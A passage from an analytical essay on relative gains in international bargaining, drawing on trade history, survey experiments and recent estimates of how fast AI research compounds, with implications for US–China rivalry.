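A and B can sometimes make a deal that doesn't depend on what B will do once it is strong. Fearon pointed out that a rising state may have reason to give away some of the sources of its strength to avoid an attack. He suggested reading the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains, and sometimes they did.

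In the illustration, suppose B shares enough of what it learns from the project with A to reduce B's chance of winning from 0.80 to 0.66. B can then demand only 63 of the stake. A gets 37 from the stake and 5 from the project, and a payment of 8 brings its total to 50. B ends with 65. B wanted to promise this outcome when its chance of winning was 0.80, but couldn't. Sharing capability reduces what B can later demand, which a payment in money does not do. This works only if B can transfer the capability and A can put it to use in time.

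Frequent renegotiation helps if the stake also arrives gradually. Suppose it comes as 10 a year for ten years, and B's chance of winning stays at 0.50 for the first two years before jumping to 0.80. B can give A the entire yield for those two years, plus B's own 10 from the project. A then collects 20 before the jump, 19 of the remaining 80 afterwards, and 15 from the project. This total of 54 is enough for A to agree. If the jump comes after one year, A's total is only 46 and it refuses. The shift is the same size in both cases, but a later one gives B more time to compensate A while A can still cancel the project.

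The states have to meet often enough to notice the change. If B grows by 5 percent a year and A by 3, B's chance rises from 0.50 to about 0.505 by the first yearly review. If B doubles every four months and A every five, B's chance reaches 0.60 by then, already past the point at which A needs compensation. The states would have to meet about every 17 days to keep the change between meetings as small as in the slow case. Reviews also give B, once it is stronger, a regular opportunity to ask for better terms.

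Dividing the project into instalments is another way to protect A. Suppose A and B divide the project that ends at 0.80 into ten equal stages, each of which gives A 0.5 and B 1 and raises B's chance by 3 points. A loses nothing in the first stage, because at 0.53 B still can't demand more than half of the stake. A loses 3 of the stake in every later stage, so it will stop after the first unless B pays it at least 2.5 for each of the others. B would be willing to pay, since it gains 4 from each of these. It also has a reason to pay on time, because A can withhold the next stage. B therefore pays A in advance, stage by stage, instead of promising to compensate it in the distant future.

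The nine payments add up to 22.5, however, and B earns only 10 from the whole project, so it can't fund them from the project alone, even in instalments. Instalments help most if B has other income that arrives between stages, or if B would otherwise have to trust A with the full sum at the start. B must finish paying before the last stage, because afterwards A has nothing more to offer.

Reversible access can limit the shift in power itself. If A leases B a machine that only A can maintain, A can answer an excessive demand by withdrawing its engineers, but it can't take back the knowledge if it has taught B to build the machine. Suppose withdrawal would reduce B's chance from 0.80 to 0.60, and A can complete it before B is able to attack. B can then demand only 57. A has 43 from the stake and 5 from the project, so a payment of 2 secures its agreement. When A can cut off access in time,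 B's bargaining power depends on the strength it would keep afterwards. An exit clause of the kind Grieco recommended is therefore much more useful when B keeps needing something from A than when B's advantage would survive A's departure, in which case it helps little.

A lease still leaves B exposed, because A could wait until B's industry depends on the machine and then raise the price. B may therefore prefer a smaller project that nobody can take away, or it may use its strength while it still has access. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) argues that the models of Fearon and Powell imply that rising states should want peace, because peace lets them keep rising. Yet Monteiro and Debs count Germany and Japan in the Second World War among weak but rising states that went to war. Peace may not let a state keep rising if its growth depends on a rival's consent, as Japan's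 did on American oil.

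## Tests on trade policy, trade flows and public opinion, 1990 to 2022

In Powell's 1991 model, a government turns down a profitable deal only when war would do little enough damage to be a real option. Grieco expected governments to worry about a partner's larger gain even when dealing with allies. Researchers have looked for evidence in trade negotiations, trade statistics and surveys. The main difficulty, as with Grieco's examples of Norway and the failed European monetary union, is distinguishing objections to a partner's larger gain from dissatisfaction with one's own gain.

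### Trade rules between allies

For his 1990 book *Cooperation Among Nations*, Grieco studied the United States and the European Community, partners that should have had little reason to compare gains. In the Tokyo Round of trade talks, which ended in 1979, governments had agreed on separate codes to reduce non-tariff barriers (obstacles to trade other than import duties) in areas such as subsidies, government purchasing, technical standards and customs valuation. Grieco compared how well the two sides made the codes work during the 1980s.

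The comparison was well designed, because the partners, the institution and the prospect of future dealings were the same for every code. If these conditions sustained cooperation, as the neoliberals thought, all the codes should have worked about equally well. But the customs valuation code worked fairly smoothly, while the codes on government purchasing and technical standards caused repeated trouble. Grieco attributed much of the difference to European fears that American firms would gain more from the difficult codes.

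Two other explanations fit the same pattern. Cheating may have been a greater danger under the codes that failed, because it is harder to check why a ministry preferred a domestic supplier than how a customs office values a shipment. European governments may also have resisted because they expected their own manufacturers to lose more orders at home than they would win in America.

Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) examined how the United States responded to Japan's support for its fighter aircraft, satellite and high-definition television industries. Yeung and Quek's *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (2022) quotes his conclusion that American policymaking showed "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior". But the George H. W. Bush administration declined to build up a domestic high-definition television industry, even though many officials and members of Congress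 feared falling behind Japan.

### The FSX fighter

The aircraft case concerned the FSX, a fighter that Japan originally meant to develop alone. Japan's industry ministry hoped that building it would teach Japanese engineers to combine complex systems, a skill they could then use on airliners. According to *The dangers of sharing knowledge with friends* (2024), a history of the dispute, Japan accepted a joint project only after more than two years of negotiation and at times massive American pressure.

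The United States and Japan signed an agreement in November 1988. Japan would pay the whole development cost of $1.2 billion, and producing at least 130 aircraft would be worth another $5 billion. American companies would receive 40 percent of the development money and 35 to 45 percent of the production money, or between $2.2 billion and $2.7 billion. General Dynamics would contribute the design of its F-16C fighter. The United States would get any technology derived from that design for free and could license the other technology Japan developed for the project. Some experts thought the Americans had a lot to learn about composite wings and advanced radar.

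Opponents of the project in Congress and the Department of Commerce thought Japan would gain far more than the United States. Senator John Heinz complained that Japan would pay about $500 million for know-how that had cost General Dynamics more than $7 billion to develop. Commerce officials asked whether Japan would learn enough to challenge American makers of commercial aircraft. If so, the project would give Japan a growth gain, because each aircraft it designed would help it design the next.

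American officials had been discussing this danger for years. In 1982 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticized an earlier agreement under which Japan built American F-15 fighters. It borrowed a principle from a 1976 Pentagon study on keeping technology from the Soviet Union. According to that principle, a country can't take back know-how once it has released it, and the recipient acquires "competence which serves as a basis for many subsequent gains". This is essentially the argument about cumulative gains that Matthews published twenty years after the study.

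Even so, the United States went ahead with the FSX. Critics forced a review when the Bush administration took office in 1989, and the final agreement contained elaborate export controls intended to keep Japan from learning too much. These controls determined how the companies worked together. They had a precedent in the F-15 program, in which the United States had supplied some of the most sensitive technology in sealed units that Japanese engineers could not open. Another precedent was Boeing, which told the several hundred Japanese engineers working on its airliners in Seattle only what they needed to know.

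If the project had been canceled, American companies would have lost their contracts, and Japan might have returned to its plan to build the fighter alone, which would have given its engineers experience. This weakened the case for refusing the deal, consistent with Liberman's argument about rivals with other options. Fear of cumulative gains therefore changed the terms of the deal but did not prevent it.

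The fear may also have been exaggerated. In 1982 Japan had only 3 or 4 percent of world aircraft sales, and its earlier attempts to build airliners had failed commercially. The General Accounting Office nevertheless predicted that Japan would eventually become a serious competitor in civil aircraft. Japan still does not compete on anything like Boeing's scale, and Mitsubishi abandoned its regional jet in 2023. Export controls may have contributed, but so may the difficulty of turning experience with a fighter into a successful airliner business.

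### Security or prosperity

The United States might have acted as it did only to protect its prosperity, and not out of concern about Japan's military power. Liberman thought earlier studies had drawn exaggerated conclusions because they failed to separate these two motives.

Suppose, for example, that the FSX project brings the United States 2 in contracts but later costs it 5 because a new Japanese competitor takes sales from Boeing. The project leaves the United States 3 worse off, so it should refuse or demand better terms even if it doesn't care how much Japan gains. If it refused, an observer who counted only the contracts would think it had turned down a profitable deal.

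The positions of the American departments support this reading. The Departments of Defense and State defended the agreement as good for the alliance, and the National Security Council backed them. Commerce led the opposition, joined by officials from Labor, Treasury and other agencies. If Americans had mainly feared a militarily stronger Japan, the Department of Defense should have been the most worried. Commerce also wanted more authority over such agreements, so its warnings may partly have been an attempt to gain control over policy.

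Security still played some part. In 1983 the Air Force opposed Nippon Steel's plan to buy an American producer of metal powders for jet engines, and the seller withdrew. In 1989 the Pentagon warned that the greatest challenge to America's technology and industrial base would come from its allies. It feared that the United States would come to depend on foreign technology for its defense. Officials could hold such views without expecting Japan to attack, because a foreign supplier can refuse to sell or can let technology leak to an enemy. The models that tie relative gains to the danger of war between the partners leave out this worry about dependence.

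American trade policy as a whole looks even less like an effort to hold back dangerous rivals. Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott found 21 American industries with special protection from imports in 1990. Many made goods such as apparel, sugar and luggage, and average hourly pay across the group was 71 percent of the manufacturing average. Machine tools, which are important for making weapons, were also on the list, but the United States was mostly protecting industries with low-paid workers or political influence.

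Liberman's cases, from before the two world wars, avoid one weakness of the studies he criticized, because the trading partners were potential enemies. But there were several great powers at the time, so the cases don't show how governments behave when only two powers matter. The trade records of the Cold War are relevant to that question.

### Trade between allies and enemies

In *Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and Free Trade* (1989), Joanne Gowa argued that trade affects the security of people who take no part in it, an effect economists call an externality. An importer compares suppliers' prices and has no reason to think about their countries' armies. But trade makes a supplier's country richer, so it can spend more on arms. The extra arms help the importer's country if they belong to an ally and endanger it if they belong to an enemy, so a government has reason to treat trade with allies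 and enemies differently.

A tariff might bring a state 4 units of income and cost its partner 10. If the partner is an ally, and the state values each unit of the ally's income at 0.5 because it adds to their common defense, the tariff leaves the state 1 worse off. If the partner is an enemy and the state values the enemy's losses at the same rate, the tariff leaves it 9 better off. Gowa expected the difference between allies and enemies to be greatest when two powers dominate the world. Allies are then less likely to change sides, so strengthening them is less risky.

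Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested these ideas in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), using trade between pairs of major powers during the eighty years beginning in 1905. Their statistical model estimated how much an alliance added to trade between two countries after accounting for factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. They reported that alliances had a large and statistically significant effect, which was stronger when there were two dominant powers than when there were several. Yeung and Quek cite the result as a sign that states take relative gains into account in trade.

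The evidence concerns what countries did, so it is more useful than the FSX debate for judging general patterns. It is less clear that the pattern comes from comparing gains. Gowa, like Morrow, argues that the danger comes from an enemy's total gain, which the enemy can spend on weapons even if the state trading with it gains more.

Alliances may also go together with trade for other reasons. Governments on good terms tend to sign both defense treaties and trade agreements. After 1945, the division between the two main alliances also separated market economies from centrally planned ones, and the two groups would have found it hard to trade freely with each other even without a military rivalry. This could partly explain why alliances mattered more in the period with two dominant powers.

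War is a harder test because each side then has every reason to fear what the other will do with its gains. Realist theories imply that at least one side should stop trading. *Sleeping with the Enemy* compared trade before, during and after wars between seven pairs of states since 1870. In most cases, war had no significant effect on trade, though it sometimes reduced trade temporarily. However, total trade can hide changes in what the countries exchange. If a government stopped selling fuel to its enemy but sold it more cloth, total trade might not fall.

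*Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* explains which products governments stop trading with an enemy by how long the enemy would need to turn its gains into military power. If that takes three years, the trade is harmless on the battlefield when the war is likely to last one year, but dangerous when both sides expect it to last five. On this account, governments would ban more products as they expect a longer war, and as the war comes closer to threatening their survival.

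According to *Trade in War*, a state ends trade in a product only if the enemy can convert the gain quickly and the state itself would lose little revenue. If the revenue is important to its long-term security, the state keeps trading even when conversion is quick. It may therefore accept a relative loss during the war to avoid being poorer afterward.

These two works add a factor that Gowa's comparison of allies with enemies leaves out, which is time. The same enemy's gains can be tolerable or intolerable depending on how long they take to become useful. This supports the idea that conversion determines how much a rival's gain matters, but slow conversion is different from compounding. An enemy may take three years to turn steel into tanks without becoming able to produce steel any faster.

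### What Americans told survey researchers

Experiments can vary one feature of a deal while leaving the rest unchanged, which historical studies can rarely do. But experiments show how respondents react to a description of a deal, and in most of them the respondents are members of the public, who don't negotiate agreements or see intelligence about a rival.

Rousseau, in *Motivations for choice the salience of relative gains in international politics* (2002), found that concern with relative gains depended on a person's beliefs, the opponent and the situation. Many people followed other rules, such as seeking an equal outcome. Some compared gains when they could win something but considered only their own result when they could lose something. These findings are hard to reconcile with any theory that assumes all states, or all people, have one fixed attitude to a partner's gain.

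In one of his experiments, he asked students at four American universities and, separately, members of the public in Virginia about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to a partner. The partner was Russia, China, Japan or Canada. Support was higher for an agreement with Russia or Canada than for one with China or Japan. Military danger alone can't explain this, because Japan was an American ally and Russia still had a vast nuclear arsenal. Respondents may have been thinking of Japan as an economic competitor. But as Yeung and Quek point out, the experiment varied only the partner, so it can't show how much the unequal split reduced support.

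Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro (2001) also varied the split. Their twelve scenarios differed in how much the United States gained compared with its partner, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. Respondents most favored restricting trade when the United States fell behind a rich enemy. That combination should also worry a government most on security grounds, since a rich enemy has the means and perhaps the motive to use its gains.

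Mutz and Kim (2017) used a national sample and got a different result. They told every respondent that a trade policy would create a certain number of American jobs, and varied whether the trading partner gained or lost jobs. In the sample as a whole, this made no difference to support for the policy. But people who believed that one country's job gains come at another's expense, or who strongly favored hierarchy among social groups, were more opposed when the partner gained too.

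The average may hide two opposite reactions, since some respondents may have disliked a policy because it helped a foreign country, and others may have disliked one because it harmed foreigners. Yeung and Quek designed their experiment to separate these reactions. In August 2018, during the US-China trade war, they surveyed 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

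Respondents rated a proposal on trade with either China or an unnamed "Country X" from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favor). Half considered removing limits on imports, which would benefit both Americans and the partner's citizens. Some of them also learned that the partner's citizens would gain significantly more. The other half considered imposing limits, which would benefit Americans and hurt the partner's citizens. Some of them learned that the foreign losses would be significantly greater than the American gains.

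| Proposal and partner | Average support without the extra information | Average support with it | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits, China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 | 0.0004 |
| Remove limits, Country X | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 | 0.083 |
| Impose limits, China | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 | 0.006 |
| Impose limits, Country X | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 | 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large by chance if the extra information had no effect. When both sides would gain and respondents learned that China would gain more, support fell by 0.71, about a third of a standard deviation, and the share in favor fell by 10.7 percentage points. Average support was still above 3, the middle of the scale. The typical respondent liked the deal less but did not reject it, like a state in Grieco's formula with moderate concern about the gap in gains.

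Support fell less when the partner was Country X than when it was China, which suggests that people care more about a rival's gain than a stranger's. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the published figures put the difference between the two effects at 0.42 with a standard error of about 0.26. If there were no real difference, one this large would still appear by chance roughly one time in ten. More nationalistic respondents reacted more strongly when the partner was China. Average support also fell among non-Republicans, from 4.71 to 4.13.

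Respondents became less supportive as the other side's losses grew, even when the partner was China. A person who wanted the largest possible lead should have welcomed those losses. In their written explanations, the share who mentioned the welfare of others rose by 16 percentage points in the China groups, and the share who gave self-serving reasons fell by the same amount. Fear of retaliation did not become more common. Grieco's equation, which counts a partner's loss as a benefit, wrongly predicts that support would rise. A formula that penalized only falling behind would predict no change, so it would also need a term for reluctance to harm others.

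Respondents may also have objected to unequal gains because they seemed unfair. Someone who thinks a trade agreement should benefit both countries equally will object to a larger Chinese gain even without fearing that China might use it against the United States. Only the comparison between China and Country X helps to distinguish these explanations, and the difference in responses is uncertain. The wording also described citizens' welfare, which may have drawn attention away from national power.

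These results suggest how voters might receive an unequal agreement, but officials can approach one differently, as they did in the FSX dispute. A small group of officials and legislators argued over engine technology, software and what Japanese engineers might do with them years later. They could rewrite the agreement to limit what Japan learned, whereas survey respondents could only approve or disapprove of the deal they were shown. Yeung and Quek recommended similar research in other countries and on forms of cooperation other than trade.

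As Yeung and Quek describe them, none of the four trade experiments varied whether the partner's gains would accumulate. A respondent who read that Chinese citizens would gain more could imagine a single increase in income or a permanently faster-growing economy. An experiment could give all respondents the same first-year gap, then tell half that it would stay constant and half that it would widen every year. If people judge deals as Matthews expected states to, support should be lower among those told the gap would widen, and lower still when the partner is a military rival.

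## How far gains in AI compound, and for whom

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own models to build the next ones. This may be the kind of feedback Matthews described, in which an advantage in one round improves a state's position in the next. How much a rival has to fear depends on the strength of that feedback and on how soon the rival can copy what the leader develops.

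### How AI speeds up AI research

*When AI builds itself*, a report by the American company Anthropic, divides the work of building a large AI model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which includes deciding what to try. If Anthropic's Claude models do some of this work faster than its staff could, the next version arrives sooner and can take on more of it.

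Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traced this loop through its steps. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computing power. The more capable model adds to the company's research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up even after the company stopped adding staff and chips. This happens when F, the product of the strengths of the steps, is greater than 1. With the paper's estimates,

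F = 1 × e × 6.5

The 1 is the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so a 1 percent rise in effort goes with a 1 percent rise in efficiency. The 6.5 converts efficiency gains into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI computes from many tests. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The least certain quantity is e, the proportional increase in research effort from one more point. F exceeds 1 only if e is above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point.

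Claude's recent history suggests a lower figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped software engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which puts F at about 0.56. Productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

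Even 9 percent is probably too high. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough guess that productivity rose 1.55 times instead of four, which would be less than 3 percent per point. Faster staff also speed up only part of the research. If salaries are a third of the cost, as in one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, quadrupling staff productivity raises total research effort only about 1.6 times.

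But e is probably rising. In the paper's model, it is the share of research spending that goes to running AI models, multiplied by a number estimated in older studies at 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, the loop sustains itself once that share passes about half, while at 0.15 it falls just short even if the whole budget goes to running models. The companies haven't published the share, though it seems to be growing quickly. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, passed its monthly payroll in April 2026. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called their calibration a first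 draft and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

For a rival, the threshold determines whether a lead shrinks or widens by itself. Suppose two countries have the same staff and chips, but one has better algorithms. Its proportional lead in algorithms will shrink if F is below 1 and grow if F is above 1.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000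 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how the staff did them, and a separate Claude model, also Anthropic's own, rated the degree of automation.

Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude finished its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would run only 1.35 times as fast. The slowest remaining step would then limit the pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human review of code had become that step at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reported that the company later found its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for people. Making those agents infinitely fast would shorten a session by only about a fifth.

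For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the test scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

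Anthropic's own estimates had been lower than METR's. A commentary on METR's assessment, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the company's September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) cites a figure of 1.7 from the documentation for another model, Haiku 5.5, and explains that METR's number is higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't released. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already passed that threshold.

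The measured effect on the models is much smaller than the effect on the work that goes into them. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers produced on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In informal polls in October, employees thought the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. The models improved about twice as fast.

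That factor of two is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analyzing the tests give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The tests favor tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would exaggerate the change. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it from the published assessment. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had already warned that knowledge of this subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose.

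F may be below 1 even if the pace has doubled. Suppose training compute stays fixed, other research inputs grow steadily, and each 1 percent of progress leads to another half percent through the loop (F = 0.5). That half percent leads to a quarter, and so on, until the total approaches 2 percent. When F is below 1, the loop multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − F), so F = 0.5 doubles it. METR's finding is therefore compatible with a loop half as strong as a self-sustaining one. In that case, progress would slow again if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

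Compounding could also slow if AI improves only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. If both use the same amount of compute and AI cuts one's use to a tenth, overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. Cutting it to a hundredth brings the factor to just under 2, which is the limit however much that process improves. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view several times during the assessment.

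### How a follower catches up

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. That put DeepSeek about four months behind OpenAI, which had released a preview of o1 the previous September. But *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that OpenAI had by then announced a better model, o3, which left the best public Chinese model a generation behind the best American one.

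This single comparison is now well over a year old, so it is weak evidence about the present lag. It also measures from release dates, which can understate the lag. When METR published its assessment, Anthropic had three unreleased models that it had finished training between July and October 2026. If a leader holds each model for three months before release and the follower releases its own immediately, an apparent four-month lag is really seven months.

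Some of the leader's advances reach a follower through spillover, meaning without the leader's consent or beyond its control. A follower learns from published research which methods work, which saves it many failed experiments. AI may speed up this copying. According to Anthropic, AI systems could reproduce research results about 20 percent of the time on one test in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later.

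A follower can also learn from the leader's model through distillation, which means sending it a large number of questions, collecting the answers and training its own model to give similar ones. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but didn't publish its evidence. Distillation requires access to the leader's model, so it doesn't work on models that the leader keeps for internal use. A thief could still steal those, because a model is a very large file of numbers and anyone who copies the file has the model.

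A stolen model gives the thief a level gain, as a shipment of machine tools would. If the model can help with research and the thief has enough computing power to run many copies, the thief also gets a growth gain. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A country that stole Claude but could run only a few hundred agents would get much less help from it.

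Hiring spreads the knowledge of how to build the next model. Total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, so more people have some of this knowledge. They can probably take it to another company in the same country more easily than to a rival state.

Leaders can reduce spillover by publishing less. Anthropic said its cuts to METR's assessment removed information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish, who worried about giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. If companies keep their most useful discoveries secret for longer as AI research speeds up, other developers may lag further behind just as the feedback gets stronger.

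### What a lag is worth when progress is fast

The same lag in months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If capability doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable.

| Time for capability to double | Ratio at a lag of 4 months | Ratio at 8 months | Ratio at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 | 1.59 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.59 | 2.52 | 4 |
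| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 months | 4 | 16 | 64 |

If AI capability grows twice as fast and the follower stays the same number of months behind, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is squared. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that two states share a stake of 100 and that each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of combined capability. If only AI capability counted, a leader four months ahead would attack when its losses from fighting would be less than about 6 if capability doubled every year, and less than about 17 if it doubled every four months. Faster progress could therefore put the follower in more danger even if it fell no further behind in time.

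These ratios make sense only if we can say what doubling capability means. Cunningham and colleagues define capability for their calculation as the exponential of the Epoch score. On that scale, the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 are an almost 9-million-fold increase, although even Anthropic's staff reported only a fourfold gain in productivity. A government trying to judge its position would do better to compare something concrete, such as how much research or weapons design each side can complete in a month.

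A large ratio can arise even when both sides are improving at the same rate. Suppose capability doubles every four months for both and the follower stays four months behind. The ratio stays at 2. Now suppose the two start level, but the leader doubles every four months and the follower every five. The ratio is also 2 after 20 months, but it reaches 4 after 40. The time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level distinguishes the two cases. It stays at four months in the first case but grows in the second, from five months at month 20 to ten at month 40.

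AI progress has sped up across rival developers before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's r1 are both reasoning models. The method sped up progress in both the US and China within a few months, so it gave OpenAI a temporary lead rather than a lasting growth advantage.

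AI that does research could spread in the same way if everyone has similar models. But if the leader keeps its best models in-house, its loop may be stronger than the follower's. With F at 0.5 for the leader and 0.3 for the follower, the loop would double the leader's pace but multiply the follower's by only about 1.4.

METR's assessment provides slight evidence of such a difference. Its estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies, so Anthropic may have sped up more than the rest of the industry. But each figure measures the current pace relative to the past pace, so a company that was previously slow could show a large acceleration while only catching up. The comparison is also between companies rather than countries. If Anthropic pulls ahead of its American competitors, China may be no further behind the best American model than it would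 have been anyway.

### From better AI to national power

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Part of the argument is the research loop, but there is also an economic loop, in which better AI earns money to buy more chips, which are used to build better AI. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company claimed that its internal use of Claude "compounds these gains" and strengthens its lead.

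A company selling shares has a reason to present its lead as durable. The economic loop also protects that lead less than one would expect from the revenue, because outside investors still provide most of the money that AI companies spend. A government that feared falling behind could finance its own companies in the same way, even if they had few customers.

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. In the model, countries are more likely to rush when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks. The first country to develop AGI gets a positive payoff, and the second gets another as the technology spreads. The second country's relative loss is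 the difference between the two payoffs. That difference grows if the first country's early use of AGI compounds, and it shrinks if the second can adopt the technology soon.

The model assumes that exactly one country develops AGI first and that AGI is a sharp break from earlier AI. Both assumptions tend to make the prize for being first larger. If AI instead improved gradually and rivals matched each new model within months, the first country would gain much less.

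Goldstein and Salib consider races with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the one before. In their example, AI that is 5 percent better than a rival's might bring an extra 5 percent of world output, and AI that is 10 percent better might bring 20 percent. They conclude that two countries have the least reason to race when they are nearly level, since the first steps ahead bring little and the other side can match them. This holds if a small lead stays small. If F is above 1, a small lead will grow, so it is worth more than its immediate benefit. Their argument therefore works best when small leads don't grow, which Cunningham and colleagues think has been the case so far.

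A shortage of computing power could keep better algorithms from producing much more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. In their example, capability equals a country's computing power multiplied by either the quality of its algorithms or its computing power, whichever is smaller. With computing power of 10, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving them from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the country gets more chips. The actual limit is less strict, but research they cite finds that algorithmic progress has mostly helped very large models. A shortage of chips therefore limits what a follower can gain by copying algorithms, which is one reason governments restrict chip exports.

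Research also uses a great deal of computing power. According to one estimate, final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and experiments took the rest. Adding more AI researchers won't help much if thousands of them have to wait for the same chips. No one knows how far clever researchers can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from past changes in prices, but their results were inconclusive.

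More chips require more data centers and electricity, and both depend on local consent. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. A country that can build power stations and data centers faster might overtake one with better algorithms.

Adoption has been slow as well. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three. If only one of two equal rivals gained that 0.8 percent, its chance of winning a war would rise from 0.50 to 0.502 in the ratio form of the contest function. Executives may be badly wrong about a technology that is changing this quickly, but there is no sign in the survey that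 AI has yet shifted economic power between countries.

Military power might shift sooner. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than in messier work. Cyberattacks depend heavily on programming, so a lead in AI could become dangerous before it changed the economy much. Supplying an army or running a factory involves more messy work, and there how quickly a country adopts a model may matter more than a short lag in building it.

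Suppose the leader needs 36 months to put a new model to work throughout its armed forces, and a follower four months behind needs only 30. The follower will have the same capability in service two months before the leader. But if AI also helps with adoption, for example by rewriting old military software, it could halve both times. The leader would then need 18 months and the follower 15, so the leader would finish one month before the follower.

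## Joint AI projects between rivals

When AI capability doubles every four months, a leader four months ahead is twice as capable as its follower. If the two built AI together and shared everything, the leader would lose that advantage and would need some other gain to make up for it. If the project preserved the advantage, the follower would be opening its laboratories to a rival and would still be behind.

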